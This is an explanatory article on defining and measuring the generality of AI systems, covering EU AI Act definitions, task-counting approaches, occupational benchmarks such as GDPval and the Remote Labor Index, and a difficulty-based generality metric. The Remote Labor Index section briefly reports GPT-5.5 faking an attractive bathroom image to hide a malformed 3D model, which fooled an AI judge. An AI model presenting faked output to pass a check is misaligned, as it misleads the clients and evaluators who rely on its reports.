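# Generality of AI systems measured by tasks, abilities and outputs

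## Three ways in which an AI system can be general

Researchers and lawmakers commonly divide artificial intelligence (AI) systems into narrow ones, which do one thing, and general ones, which do many. Where a system falls depends on what one counts. An image classifier is a program that receives a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "stop sign". It performs one task, relies on one ability, recognizing images, and nearly always produces one kind of output, a label, so it is narrow on all three counts. But hospitals, car makers and supermarkets all use image classifiers, and an economist who counted the sectors that use the technology would call it general.

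The example comes from Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022). Their paper, *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, distinguishes four dimensions along which a system can be general: task, ability, output and domain. The first version was four pages long, and a revised version appeared in a journal in 2023. They wrote it to influence the European Union's AI Act, which was then in draft, but its vocabulary is useful well beyond that law. Three of the five authors listed an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI.

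### Task, ability, output and domain

Gutierrez and colleagues define a task as a distinct type of problem, a goal, or a set of actions that a system must carry out. Summarizing a text is a task. An ability is a broader category of actions or processes, such as language, vision, reasoning or search. Some systems, like the image classifier, have one core ability. OpenAI's DALL-E, which draws a picture from a written description, combines two, processing text and generating images, so it is more general in ability. An output is the result of a task, such as an essay, an image, the moves of a game, the actions that drive a car, or confirmation that a face belongs to a certain person. A domain is a sector of the economy, such as health care, education or defense.

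The distinction between task and ability needs the most care. Most large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can process text, but Gutierrez and colleagues object that "processing text" is not a well-specified task. The phrase gives no goal or result, so an engineer couldn't check whether a system had succeeded. "Summarize this ten-page contract in one paragraph" gives both, and a reader can check whether the summary leaves out the termination clause. Processing text is an ability that can be observed only through specific tasks like this one, and many tasks use it, including summarizing, labelling data and answering a given class of questions. A single task, such as driving a car, can also require many abilities. A system may therefore look broad when one counts its tasks and narrow when one counts its abilities, or the reverse.

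The *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, or OECD (2022), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, sorts nearly everything AI systems do into seven categories of task. The first is recognition, which covers identifying and categorizing images, sounds and text, and whose typical output is one label. Gutierrez and colleagues call this an ability, not a task. The seven categories are very coarse. A chatbot that can translate, summarize and write computer code could fit entirely under "interaction support", while a program that flags suspicious card payments would fall under "event detection". The OECD does allow for systems that combine several categories. Even so, anyone counting tasks first has to decide how finely to divide them, and the definitions alone do not settle that.

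### Domain as a place of use

Domain differs from the other three because it describes where a system is used more than the system itself. Suppose a company licenses its face-matching program to a phone maker, and a year later also to an airport and a bank. The number of domains has tripled, but the program is the same, so no test of it could reveal the change.

The OECD's framework puts the sector in which a system works under "Economic Context", separate from "Task & Output". According to the framework, economic context usually belongs to a particular application and not to a generic system. The framework also distinguishes AI "in the lab", before deployment, from AI "in the field". Developers can describe a system's tasks and outputs in the lab, but economic context applies to systems in the field.

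Gutierrez and colleagues treat domain as a proxy for how well a system meets the needs of the people in a sector, such as teachers, parents, administrators and students in education. But to serve all of these people, a system would have to plan lessons, report on progress, draw up timetables and tutor children, which are all tasks. Domain in this sense largely repeats what a count of tasks would show. The term can also mean the range of places where people use a system, but that tracks sales and deployment, so neither meaning gives a fourth measure of what the system itself can do.

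Domain does matter a good deal for harm. The OECD gives the example of facial recognition, which works well for securing a smartphone but can infringe human rights in other settings. Lawmakers care about harm, which is probably why legal definitions of generality include places of use.

### Generality and capability

None of these counts measures how good a system is. Gutierrez and colleagues call that capability, meaning competence, accuracy or effectiveness. They define generality as how broadly and evenly capability is distributed. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is highly capable but narrow. At the other extreme, they place a very general system of low capability, which does many things but is mediocre at all of them.

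The word "evenly" matters because two systems can have the same average score but differ in generality. On a test with ten tasks, one system might score 100 percent on a single task and zero on the other nine, while another scores 10 percent on every task. Both average 10 percent, but the first is a specialist and the second a weak generalist. A measure of generality therefore has to reflect how evenly the scores are spread, as well as being separate from a measure of capability, which reflects how high they are.

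In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) distinguish generality from capability. They reserve "frontier AI" for models at or near the state of the art and point out that a general-purpose model need not be one of these, because generality concerns the range of tasks a model performs, not how it compares with its contemporaries. On this view, an old and clumsy language model remains general when a better one comes out. People often conflate generality with capability, partly because the best-known general systems are also among the strongest.

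### The European drafts

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, made the question of what to count urgent. The Commission proposed to sort AI systems by risk, relying on a system's "intended purpose", the use that its provider has in mind for it. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, trace the notion to product safety law, where it works well enough because the maker of a device usually knows what the device is for. It also suits an AI system built to screen job applicants, but not GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released in June 2020. GPT-3 had no intended purpose in this sense, so it was not obvious how the proposed law would classify it.

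The first fix came in November 2021 from the Council of the EU, where the governments of the member states negotiate. Slovenia, which held the rotating presidency, drafted a compromise text, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It described general-purpose AI systems as those "able to perform generally applicable functions". Its examples included translating, answering questions, detecting patterns, recognizing images or speech, and generating audio or video. Under the draft, these systems have no intended purpose, and putting one on the market would not in itself trigger any of the Act's requirements. The duties would fall on whoever later marketed or used the system for a definite purpose.

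After taking over the presidency, France turned the description into a formal definition in May 2022, in the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The French draft kept the list of functions and added that a general-purpose system "may be used in a plurality of contexts" and that others may build it into multiple AI systems. It also replaced "able to perform" with "intended by the provider to perform". This change is a little odd, because the problem with these systems was that they lacked an intended purpose. The text that went to ministers at the end of the year, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), kept this definition almost word for word.

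In terms of the four dimensions, the "functions" in these drafts, such as image recognition and translation, are closer to abilities than to tasks, and "a plurality of contexts" refers to domain. The wording doesn't require a system to do more than one thing. An image classifier qualifies because it performs a generally applicable function and works in many contexts, although it is a textbook case of a narrow system. Triguero, Molina and colleagues (2023), in *General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems (GPAIS)*, report that the definition was heavily criticized because a simple image or speech recognizer would meet it. Gutierrez and colleagues also criticize the use of the word "function". They found "function" or "functions" twelve times in one version of the proposal, with meanings that ranged from the objective of a system to the role of a person.

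Mistaking a narrow system for a general-purpose one had opposite consequences in the Slovenian and French drafts. Under the Slovenian text, the maker of a speech recognizer could call it general-purpose and have no obligations when selling it as such. The French text imposed obligations on general-purpose systems that might be used in high-risk applications, with exceptions for small and medium-sized firms and for providers who in good faith ruled out such uses. The same speech recognizer might then be subject to rules that the drafters had devised for far broader systems. Whether a legislature wants to exempt general-purpose systems or regulate them, it needs a definition that distinguishes them from narrow ones.

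### A definition that rests on tasks

Gutierrez and colleagues define a general-purpose AI system as one that "can accomplish or be adapted to accomplish a range of distinct tasks". These must include some "for which it was not intentionally and specifically trained". A fixed-purpose system, by contrast, performs only the tasks that its developers trained it for. People choose tasks for a general-purpose system after its initial training, perhaps with some further training. The main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a text and which developers then adapted to translation and to writing code.

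The OECD had proposed a similar idea some months earlier, in a paragraph of its framework that described generality as a system's ability to perform several tasks, including ones it was not initially trained for.

The condition about training excludes some systems that perform several tasks, as well as image classifiers. For example, a voice assistant might set alarms, recognize songs and read out the weather, with a separate model behind each function. Gutierrez and colleagues count such an assistant as fixed-purpose, because each model does only what its developers trained it to do. Their post on the OECD's website, *The European Union could rethink its definition of General Purpose AI Systems*, distinguishes the breadth that comes from bundling models from the breadth of a system that can take on unforeseen tasks. The distinction is sensible, since a regulator can list the purposes of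 a bundle in advance. But it means that their definition does not measure breadth alone. A single model with a handful of tasks, one of them unforeseen, could meet the definition even though a bundle of a hundred specialized models would not.

Triguero and colleagues call a system "closed-world" general-purpose if it handles several tasks, even when its developers foresaw and trained it for every one, and "open-world" if it can also handle tasks that arise later. They treat this additional ability as a higher degree of generality, whereas Gutierrez and colleagues call a system general-purpose only if it has that ability.

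The phrase "be adapted to" has also caused problems. Triguero and colleagues describe a rival definition that removes it, on the grounds that adaptation leaves too much latitude. For example, a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, that someone has specialized for translation cannot easily do anything else. The phrase is also hard to reconcile with the exclusion of image classifiers, because engineers routinely retrain a classifier of everyday photographs to sort medical scans. Whether that is a new task or the old one with new labels again depends on how finely one divides tasks.

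Gutierrez and colleagues call the task the building block of what AI systems achieve. A task may stay within one ability and one domain or cut across several, so a definition based on tasks can cover systems of very different design. Tasks also stay comparable across systems, however unusual the outputs are. Their OECD post adds a practical reason: machine learning researchers already organize their work by task. These are good arguments against the drafts' loose use of "functions", but weaker ones against using outputs. Counting individual essays would measure nothing, since no two are alike, but one can still count kinds of output, such as text, images and steering commands. Gutierrez and colleagues also show that "functions" was a poor name for abilities, but not that abilities can't be measured.

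Tasks have nonetheless become the usual basis for defining generality. The final AI Act covers models that competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines general-purpose systems as those that perform a variety of tasks instead of specializing in one function or domain. The report includes models that predict the structure of diverse classes of molecules, because developers can adapt them to a variety of tasks. Such a model works in one area of science and produces one family of outputs, so it would probably be classed as narrow if generality were measured by outputs or domains.

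Gutierrez and colleagues offer definitions and brief examples but no measurements. They judge the image classifier in a single sentence and qualify their judgment of its output with "probably". They acknowledge that their definition is largely qualitative, and write that a system is more general-purpose the wider the variety of tasks it performs and the fewer of them its developers trained it for. Others have since proposed explicit grades. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes a five-level scale by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, who objected to an earlier scheme that sorted systems only into "narrow" and "general". Placing a real system on any such scale requires testing it on a wide range of tasks, which Gutierrez and colleagues left to further research.

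## Measuring generality by the tasks a system performs

To measure generality by tasks, a tester lists tasks, removes duplicates and has the system attempt the rest. The tester then either averages the scores or sets a pass mark and counts the passes. A result such as "passes 40 of 50 tasks" depends on the tester's choices as well as on the system, and some of those choices can change which of two systems ranks higher.

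### How finely to divide the list

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compared the definitions that various groups had proposed for the AI Act. All of them referred to different functions, tasks or purposes, but none explained how to tell one from another. Uuk and colleagues call all three "distinct tasks". Under one of the definitions, which Moës proposed in 2022, a system would be general-purpose if one could reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of tasks, for example ten or more, from an official EU list.

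No such list existed, so Uuk and colleagues looked for substitutes. The US Department of Labor's O\*NET database, which describes what people do in each occupation, contains about 19,500 task statements and about 300 broader "intermediate work activities", such as analysing data or coaching, an average of 65 statements per activity. A program that could do everything under one activity and nothing else would score about 65 on the task list and 1 on the activity list. With a threshold of ten, it would count as general-purpose on the task list but narrow on the activity list.

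Neither list is obviously right. The long list has separate entries for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, which hardly anyone would call two tasks. The short list has entries as broad as "analysing data", which is no better specified than "processing text". Uuk and colleagues ask for entries that overlap as little as possible and are abstract enough to be meaningful, but not so abstract that they are hard to apply, though they give no rule for making such a list.

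Testers could use results to decide whether two tasks are distinct. If every system that succeeds at one task also succeeds at another, the second adds no information and testers can merge the two. But the answer depends on which systems they test. Translating into French and translating into German are separate skills for most people, and they were separate for older translation programs, which engineers built one language pair at a time. A large language model can usually do both or neither. Because tasks that are distinct for people may not be distinct for a machine, a list based on human jobs will tend to overstate the breadth of a system that learns those tasks together.

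Lists also differ in the kinds of tasks they include. BIG-bench, a collection of tests for language models, had 213 tasks in 2023. One is to find the legal moves in a given chess position, and another is to evaluate a random Boolean expression, a formula built from "true" and "false". The collection has nearly as many entries as the short O\*NET list, but a self-driving car would fail practically all of them because it doesn't answer questions in text. A score of 80 percent on BIG-bench would reflect success at very different kinds of tasks than the same score on O\*NET activities.

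Any list of tasks would also need updating as new products create new tasks. Uuk and colleagues suggest that European benchmarking authorities and the expert board set up by the AI Act do this. Until someone maintains such a list, companies have to classify their own systems. Uuk and colleagues cite a survey of European start-ups, carried out while the Council's definition was still under discussion, in which 45 percent said their systems were general-purpose and another 13 percent were unsure. The firms that said yes probably took the Council's broad wording literally, since it is hard to believe that nearly half of the start-ups were building anything like GPT-3.

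### Quantity, performance, adaptability and emergence

Uuk and colleagues describe four approaches to deciding whether a system is general-purpose. They assess whether a regulator could apply each approach without much burden, whether it works for vision, speech and robotics as well as text, and whether it would remain usable if the technology changed.

The quantity approach counts the distinct tasks that a system could in principle perform. It is simple to apply once a regulator has published a list of tasks and a threshold. However, it gives developers near the threshold a reason to limit the number of tasks or undercount them. If the threshold were ten, for example, a developer might stop at nine tasks or describe ten tasks as nine. Counting what a system could do "in principle" also includes tasks it would do badly. A rudimentary autocomplete program could in principle write the rest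 of a complex report, but the result would be poor.

The performance approach counts only the tasks a system does well. Regulators could draw on many existing benchmarks, or standard tests with a common scoring method, for text, audio, video and speech. They would still have to choose among them, since many published benchmarks go unused and some measure their target in a misleading way. Someone must also decide what level of performance is satisfactory for each task. Uuk and colleagues warn that developers hoping to avoid regulation may deliberately make their systems fall short of that level.

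Adaptability is how easily a system takes on a new task. Testers measure it by zero-shot and few-shot performance, which is how well the system does with no examples of the task or only a few. A facial recognition system can't do anything without a picture of a face, but players of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game built on GPT-3, found prompts that got the underlying model to do unrelated tasks. Testing adaptability can therefore identify systems that do more than their makers say they are for, and it can be applied to images or robots as well as text. However, some systems without a fixed purpose don't learn from a few examples, so failing the test is only weak evidence that a system has a fixed purpose. Testers also have to limit the number of examples and the amount of retraining, because otherwise an image classifier that engineers retrain on medical scans would pass.

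Emergence refers to abilities that appear as developers scale a system up. A model with one billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, may fail at a task that the same design manages with 100 billion. By late 2022 researchers had reported more than a hundred examples, nearly all in language models. Emergence matters for law because nobody can define the purpose of a system whose abilities its developer hasn't yet discovered. But it is a poor test of generality because a regulator can't observe an ability before it emerges. Uuk and colleagues also accept that the absence of emergence shouldn't disqualify a system. Emergence describes how a system gained its abilities more than how many tasks it can perform, so a model could acquire one surprising ability and remain quite narrow.

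Uuk and colleagues recommend classifying a system as general-purpose if it passes an agreed threshold on any of the four approaches. They also say that the approaches work best together and that narrow systems should be excluded. These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because a rule that accepts any one of four criteria is at least as permissive as the loosest of them. The autocomplete program, for example, would qualify through the quantity approach alone.

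### Averages and pass marks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose doing without a fixed list. They define the generality of a model as its expected performance across a "task environment", a possibly infinite set of tasks in which each has some probability of coming up. For a finite set this is a weighted average:

generality = sum over all tasks *t* of Q(*t*) × f(*t*)

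Here f(*t*) is the model's score on task *t*, between 0 and 1, and Q(*t*) is the probability of drawing that task. Dhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The first decides that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that excels at those two but fails at polo. The second optimizes average performance over the whole environment and gets a robot that copes with all three. The third looks for a hidden quantity, "athletic intelligence", which doesn't help. Dhar and colleagues conclude that generality can be evaluated without a permanent list of key tasks, and without assuming that a single trait called intelligence explains success.

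Their definition can accommodate new tasks, because a tester can draw a fresh sample each year. But the tester still has to decide which tasks to include when defining Q. The sample that Dhar and colleagues ask for must be diverse and representative, and it can only be representative of a population that the tester has already described and weighted.

The paper also gives a statistical reason for using many tasks. It calculates that testing on *n* independent tasks instead of one cuts the error in the estimate by a factor of about √*n*, so a hundred tasks would cut it to a tenth. The final formula is too optimistic in treating extra questions within a task as equivalent to extra tasks, since an earlier step of the same proof contains a term that shrinks only when the number of tasks grows. Asking a thousand questions on each of ten tasks would measure performance on those tasks well, but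 the sample would still contain only ten tasks.

Changing the pass mark can reverse a comparison between two systems with the same average score. Suppose system A scores 1 on five of ten tasks and 0 on the rest, while system B scores 0.5 on all ten. If generality is the average score with equal weights, both have a generality of 0.5. If it is the number of tasks passed, a pass mark of 0.4 makes B twice as general as A, because B passes ten tasks and A passes five. With a pass mark of 0.6, A is more general, because it still passes five tasks and B passes none.

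The weights matter just as much. If the five tasks A does well make up 80 percent of what users ask for, A's average rises to 0.8 and B's stays at 0.5. Splitting each of those five tasks into three, and leaving the rest alone, also raises A's average, to 0.75 on a list of twenty. Using an average therefore doesn't avoid the problems that these choices cause for a count.

Dhar and colleagues partly recognize this later in the same paper, where they write that a rule depending only on the mean gives the same score to systems that behave differently. They add a measure of how success is spread over tasks of different difficulty. This is hard to reconcile with their own definition of generality as a mean, and judging by A and B, the later argument seems better.

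Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, encountered the same problem when it tested models on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two leaders, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. A month later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported on six models, including the successors of those two. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. How much of the job these systems appear able to do therefore depends on whether one averages their rubric scores or counts the models that are fit to be hired.

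### Tests drawn from real occupations

The broadest task tests of 2025 and 2026 take their tasks from paid work, which gives the weights some connection to the economy. The best known is OpenAI's *GDPval*. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of US gross domestic product, and looked in each for the five predominantly digital occupations that pay the most in total wages. An occupation counted as digital if a language model classified at least 60 percent of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, as digital. The test covers 44 of the 831 occupations for which they had wage data, with 30 tasks for each occupation and 1,320 in all.

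Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each consists of a request, often with reference files, and a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Experts from the same occupation then compare the model's product with a human expert's, without being told which is which. At the launch in autumn 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons on a public subset of 220 tasks. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both wins alone and wins plus ties, so the same judgments yield two pass rates. The judgments are also fairly noisy, since human graders agreed with one another only 71 percent of the time.

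Another test of paid work that month produced a far lower score. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected 240 complete freelance projects, including animation, architecture, product design and data analysis. They first tried O\*NET but found it less suited to freelance work, so they used the 64 categories of Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They excluded work that needs physical labor, takes time to show results or is hard for graders to inspect. This left 43 eligible categories, and the finished index covers 23. A project passes if human evaluators judge that a reasonable client would accept the result and that it is at least as good as the professional's work. The best agent passed 2.5 percent of the projects.

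Some of the gap between 47.6 and 2.5 percent exists because the freelance projects were larger, taking professionals 28.9 hours on average, against 7 hours for a GDPval task. Mazeika and colleagues also attribute the gap to GDPval testing kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. If so, its 44 occupations contain far fewer than 44 kinds of task. GDPval also includes design files, audio, video and customer support conversations, but the criticism has some force because a memo for a pharmacist and a memo for a property manager may differ mainly in their subject.

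Scores on the freelance projects rose quickly in the eight months after the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The models' successes were not concentrated among the jobs that are quick for people. The models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly.

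The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that developed the index with the company Scale AI, also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, but it passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people had passed 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, while the 3D model it was supposed to show was malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch that. Such overcounting is a serious failing in a measurement of breadth, because a tester who relied on the AI judge would have credited GPT-5.5 with nearly three times as many tasks as it could do.

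GDPval's later results are harder to read as a measure of breadth. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* runs the public tasks on new models and ranks them by Elo rating, as in chess, using blind comparisons of two models' work. In late 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 points, but Meta's Muse Wonder Full and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro were within ten points of it, well inside the margin of error. On the usual Elo scale, Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, rated 1600, means it would win about four in five comparisons against that model. The rating doesn't show in how many of the 44 occupations Opus 5.5 would satisfy an employer.

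OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, which has longer assignments from fields such as consulting, finance and design. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra. The gain suggests rising capability, but it doesn't show how wide a range of tasks either model can perform.

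Other groups have tried to cover more of the economy. *Agents' Last Exam* (June 2026) is a benchmark whose tasks come from projects that more than 300 practitioners had completed. It divides US work into 55 industries and covers all of them, compared with 16 for GDPval and 14 for the Remote Labor Index. GDPval therefore covers nine sectors, 44 occupations or 16 industries, depending on the classification. Covering every industry means less if each gets only a few tasks. The scores that OpenAI published cover 122 tasks, little more than two per industry, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). On those tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, with partial credit for unfinished work.

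*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) extends GDPval with 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, bringing the total to 80 occupations. Experts take a median of 4.0 hours on the new tasks, compared with 2.34 hours on the public GDPval tasks. The paper's own results use only the original 220 tasks, so the new ones remain available for later tests. *APEX-Agents* (2026) has 480 tasks, more than twice as many as public GDPval, but they cover only three jobs in professional services. Counting tasks alone would therefore make APEX-Agents seem broader than GDPval, even though it covers far fewer occupations.

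*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these efforts by number of tasks, with more than 6,000 derived from O\*NET and over 60,000 evaluations from experienced workers. It tested whether AI improves in sudden jumps on a few tasks or gradually on many, and found mostly gradual improvement. This is direct evidence of widening competence, but only within text work, because the study selected tasks that consist of text and that a language model could plausibly address. A model that improved evenly across all 6,000 tasks might still be unable to do other kinds of work, such as drawing a floor plan.

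All of these suites leave out manual work, and they sample the rest unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared benchmarks for AI agents with the actual distribution of work. It found that management and law are underrepresented even though they are highly digitized, and that benchmark designers concentrate on skills such as getting information and working with computers while neglecting interaction with other people. GDPval excludes communication between individuals and supplies the full context of each task in the request. Most of these suites also don't test whether a system can work out what a client wants. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect systems that score higher on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents to be more useful in practice. But they think the tasks are too self-contained for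 a high score to mean that AI could take over whole digital professions.

### Bundles and tasks nobody trained for

A single model and a bundle of specialized models could both score high on any of these suites. For example, a company could build a separate model for each of the 44 occupations in GDPval and put them all behind one interface, as in a voice assistant. Counting tasks would rate the bundle the same as a single model that does all the work. That is reasonable for a customer who needs only those 44 kinds of work, but the difference between the designs matters when someone needs another kind.

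To detect this kind of generality, a tester needs tasks that the developer never trained the system to do. Such tasks are easy to find for a bundle of separate parts, because each part has a known purpose, but much harder to find for a large language model. Its training text contains examples of an enormous range of tasks, and developers now train directly for professional work. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-6.2 Astra to produce slides, spreadsheets and documents that follow the conventions of law, sales, finance and accounting. Success on such assignments is real breadth, but the developer planned it, so it counts for little under a definition that demands unforeseen tasks. GPT-3's ability to translate was a clearer case of generality in this sense.

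Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 test projects private, which stops a model from memorizing the answers but doesn't stop a developer from training it on thousands of other logo designs and floor plans. Hong and colleagues compare such training to teaching a student to the test. A better check would use a kind of task that didn't exist when training ended, but such tasks are rare in ordinary jobs, so a test made up of them would not represent the economy.

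The result also depends on who writes the request. Casares, Loe and colleagues (2022), in *How General-Purpose Is a Language Model?*, objected that reports of models solving untrained tasks often relied on hand-picked tasks, the best available prompts and a lenient reading of the answers. They studied people prompting GPT-3 directly, in their own way, and concluded that it had a limited understanding of human commands and was far from being a general-purpose system in such conditions. GPT-3 is now very old, and developers have since trained chatbots specifically to follow instructions, so this conclusion no longer holds for current models. It is still useful to distinguish a model's potential breadth, meaning the tasks an expert can get it to perform, from the breadth ordinary users get in practice.

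### The model or the whole system

Modern AI products combine a model with standing instructions, a web browser, programs for running code and sometimes other AI models it can call on. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools. Companies often don't disclose how their products work, so outsiders may be unable to separate the parts. A score for the model alone would also be a poor guide to how the product performs for its users.

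Burnell and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of treating the whole system as the unit of measurement. A model then becomes more intelligent when engineers improve the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Tools can also change what a test measures. A question about a historical event tests memory if the system has to answer unaided, but search ability if it can look the answer up. This is a bigger problem for measuring abilities than for counting tasks, since a client who wants a correct date doesn't care where it came from. For a fair comparison with people, Burnell and colleagues want the human participants to have the same tools.

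Changing the prompt can noticeably raise a model's scores, even when the model itself stays the same. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and to look at its documents as images before handing them in. GPT-5 then inspected its work this way in 97 percent of cases, up from 15 percent, and the share of slide presentations with serious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent. Experts' preference for its work rose by five percentage points.

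For its 2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each model a desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. It also added a second agent that criticizes the first one's work until it accepts the work or the budget runs out. The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent therefore reflects both better models and better equipment, and the published scores don't separate the two. The 15.8 percent score is a sound measure of what AI systems can now do, but the increase probably overstates how much broader the models have become since 2025.

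The choice of unit also makes it harder to distinguish a bundle of models from a general model. A language model that passes picture requests to a separate image generator is part of a two-model system. The language model determines when to call the generator and what instructions to send, and it can do so for requests that no engineer foresaw. A voice assistant that sends every question about rain to its weather program follows a fixed rule. The number of models in a system therefore matters less than whether the system can combine them for a new task.

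Benchmark comparisons can depend on whether a score measures a model alone or together with its fallback. In the comparison on *Agents' Last Exam*, GPT-6.2 Astra's score covers all 122 tasks, while Claude Fable 5.2's covers 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model had taken over. Artificial Analysis labels its leading Claude entries "Default Fallback", which suggests that it ranks the model and its fallback together. The nine tasks would count as failures if the score measured Fable 5.2 alone, but if it measured the product, whatever output the customer received would be graded. Excluding the tasks avoids this decision but means that the two systems are scored on different sets of tasks.

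## Separating breadth of success from level of success

System A from the earlier example, which passes five of ten tasks and fails the rest, has the same average score as system B, which scores one half on all ten. An obvious way to distinguish them is to report the variance of each system's scores beside the average. Variance is low when the scores are close together, so B, whose variance is zero, would count as more general.

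Some researchers assess breadth of success separately from level of success. According to the survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), a robust agent should have both a high overall score and low variance across task categories. It gives the example of an agent that books 95 percent of airline reservations correctly but does poorly with hotels and car rentals. In this case, variance reveals the weakness because booking a hotel is about as hard as booking a flight.

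It works less well when problems differ in difficulty. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) compares a calculator that can multiply only even numbers with an ordinary pocket calculator, which fails only when the numbers have too many digits for it. Both fail at some multiplications, but only the even-number calculator seems narrow, because it fails at problems as easy as 3 × 5.

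When every answer is scored right or wrong, variance can't distinguish between two calculators that each solve 60 percent of a test. The variance equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of right answers, so both calculators have a variance of 0.24, whichever problems they solve. Hernández-Orallo (2019) concludes in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that the average determines the variance under such scoring, so the two numbers can't measure different things.

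### A metric based on difficulty

In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) measure evenness relative to difficulty. The tester assigns each problem a difficulty *h* and calculates the system's average success at each difficulty, ψ(*h*), which lies between 0 and 1. Two numbers summarize the curve of ψ(*h*) against *h*.

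Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

Capability has the same units as difficulty. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5. Adding more easy problems to the test would raise this system's average score but not its capability, because each difficulty level has the same weight however many problems it contains.

Generality depends on where along the difficulty scale the successes lie. Its calculation starts from the first moment of the curve, which weights each success by its difficulty:

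M = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

Dividing M by Ψ gives the average difficulty of the system's successes. The spread, S, and the generality are then:

S = √(2M − Ψ²)

generality = 1/S

A system that solves everything up to one difficulty and nothing beyond it is maximally general. To see why, capability Ψ can be treated as a fixed amount of success to distribute over the difficulty scale, with at most 1 at any point. The average difficulty of the successes is lowest when this amount fills the scale completely from the easiest problems upward until it runs out. The curve is then a step that drops from 1 to 0 at difficulty Ψ. Its successes have an average difficulty of Ψ/2, so M is Ψ²/2 and S is zero. Any other curve with the same area leaves some easier problems unsolved while solving harder ones, which raises M and therefore S.

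The system with the step curve solves every problem below its difficulty limit, whatever kind of problem it is. Such a system can be perfectly general even if its limit is low, just as a pocket calculator is general at multiplication.

The table shows four systems tested on difficulties from 0 to 10. All four have a capability of 5.

| What the system solves | Average difficulty of successes | M | Spread | Generality |
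|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything above 5, nothing below | 7.5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |
| Half of the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| Everything up to 4, half from 4 to 6 | 2.6 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| Everything up to 5, nothing above | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |

For the system that tapers off between 4 and 6, the area is 4 + ½ × 2 = 5. Its first moment is 8 up to difficulty 4 plus 5 beyond it, or 13, so the spread is √(26 − 25) = 1. On a test with the same number of problems at each difficulty, all four systems would average 50 percent. System A from the earlier example could belong in the top or bottom row, depending on whether the five tasks it passes are the hardest or the easiest.

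A curve that never rises could come from a group of step-like systems with different limits, and the spread, S, is the standard deviation of those limits. For the tapering system, half the limits would be at 4 and half at 6, so S is 1. In *I.G*, the notes that introduced the metric, Hernández-Orallo (2018) proves this result for limits that follow a bell-shaped distribution.

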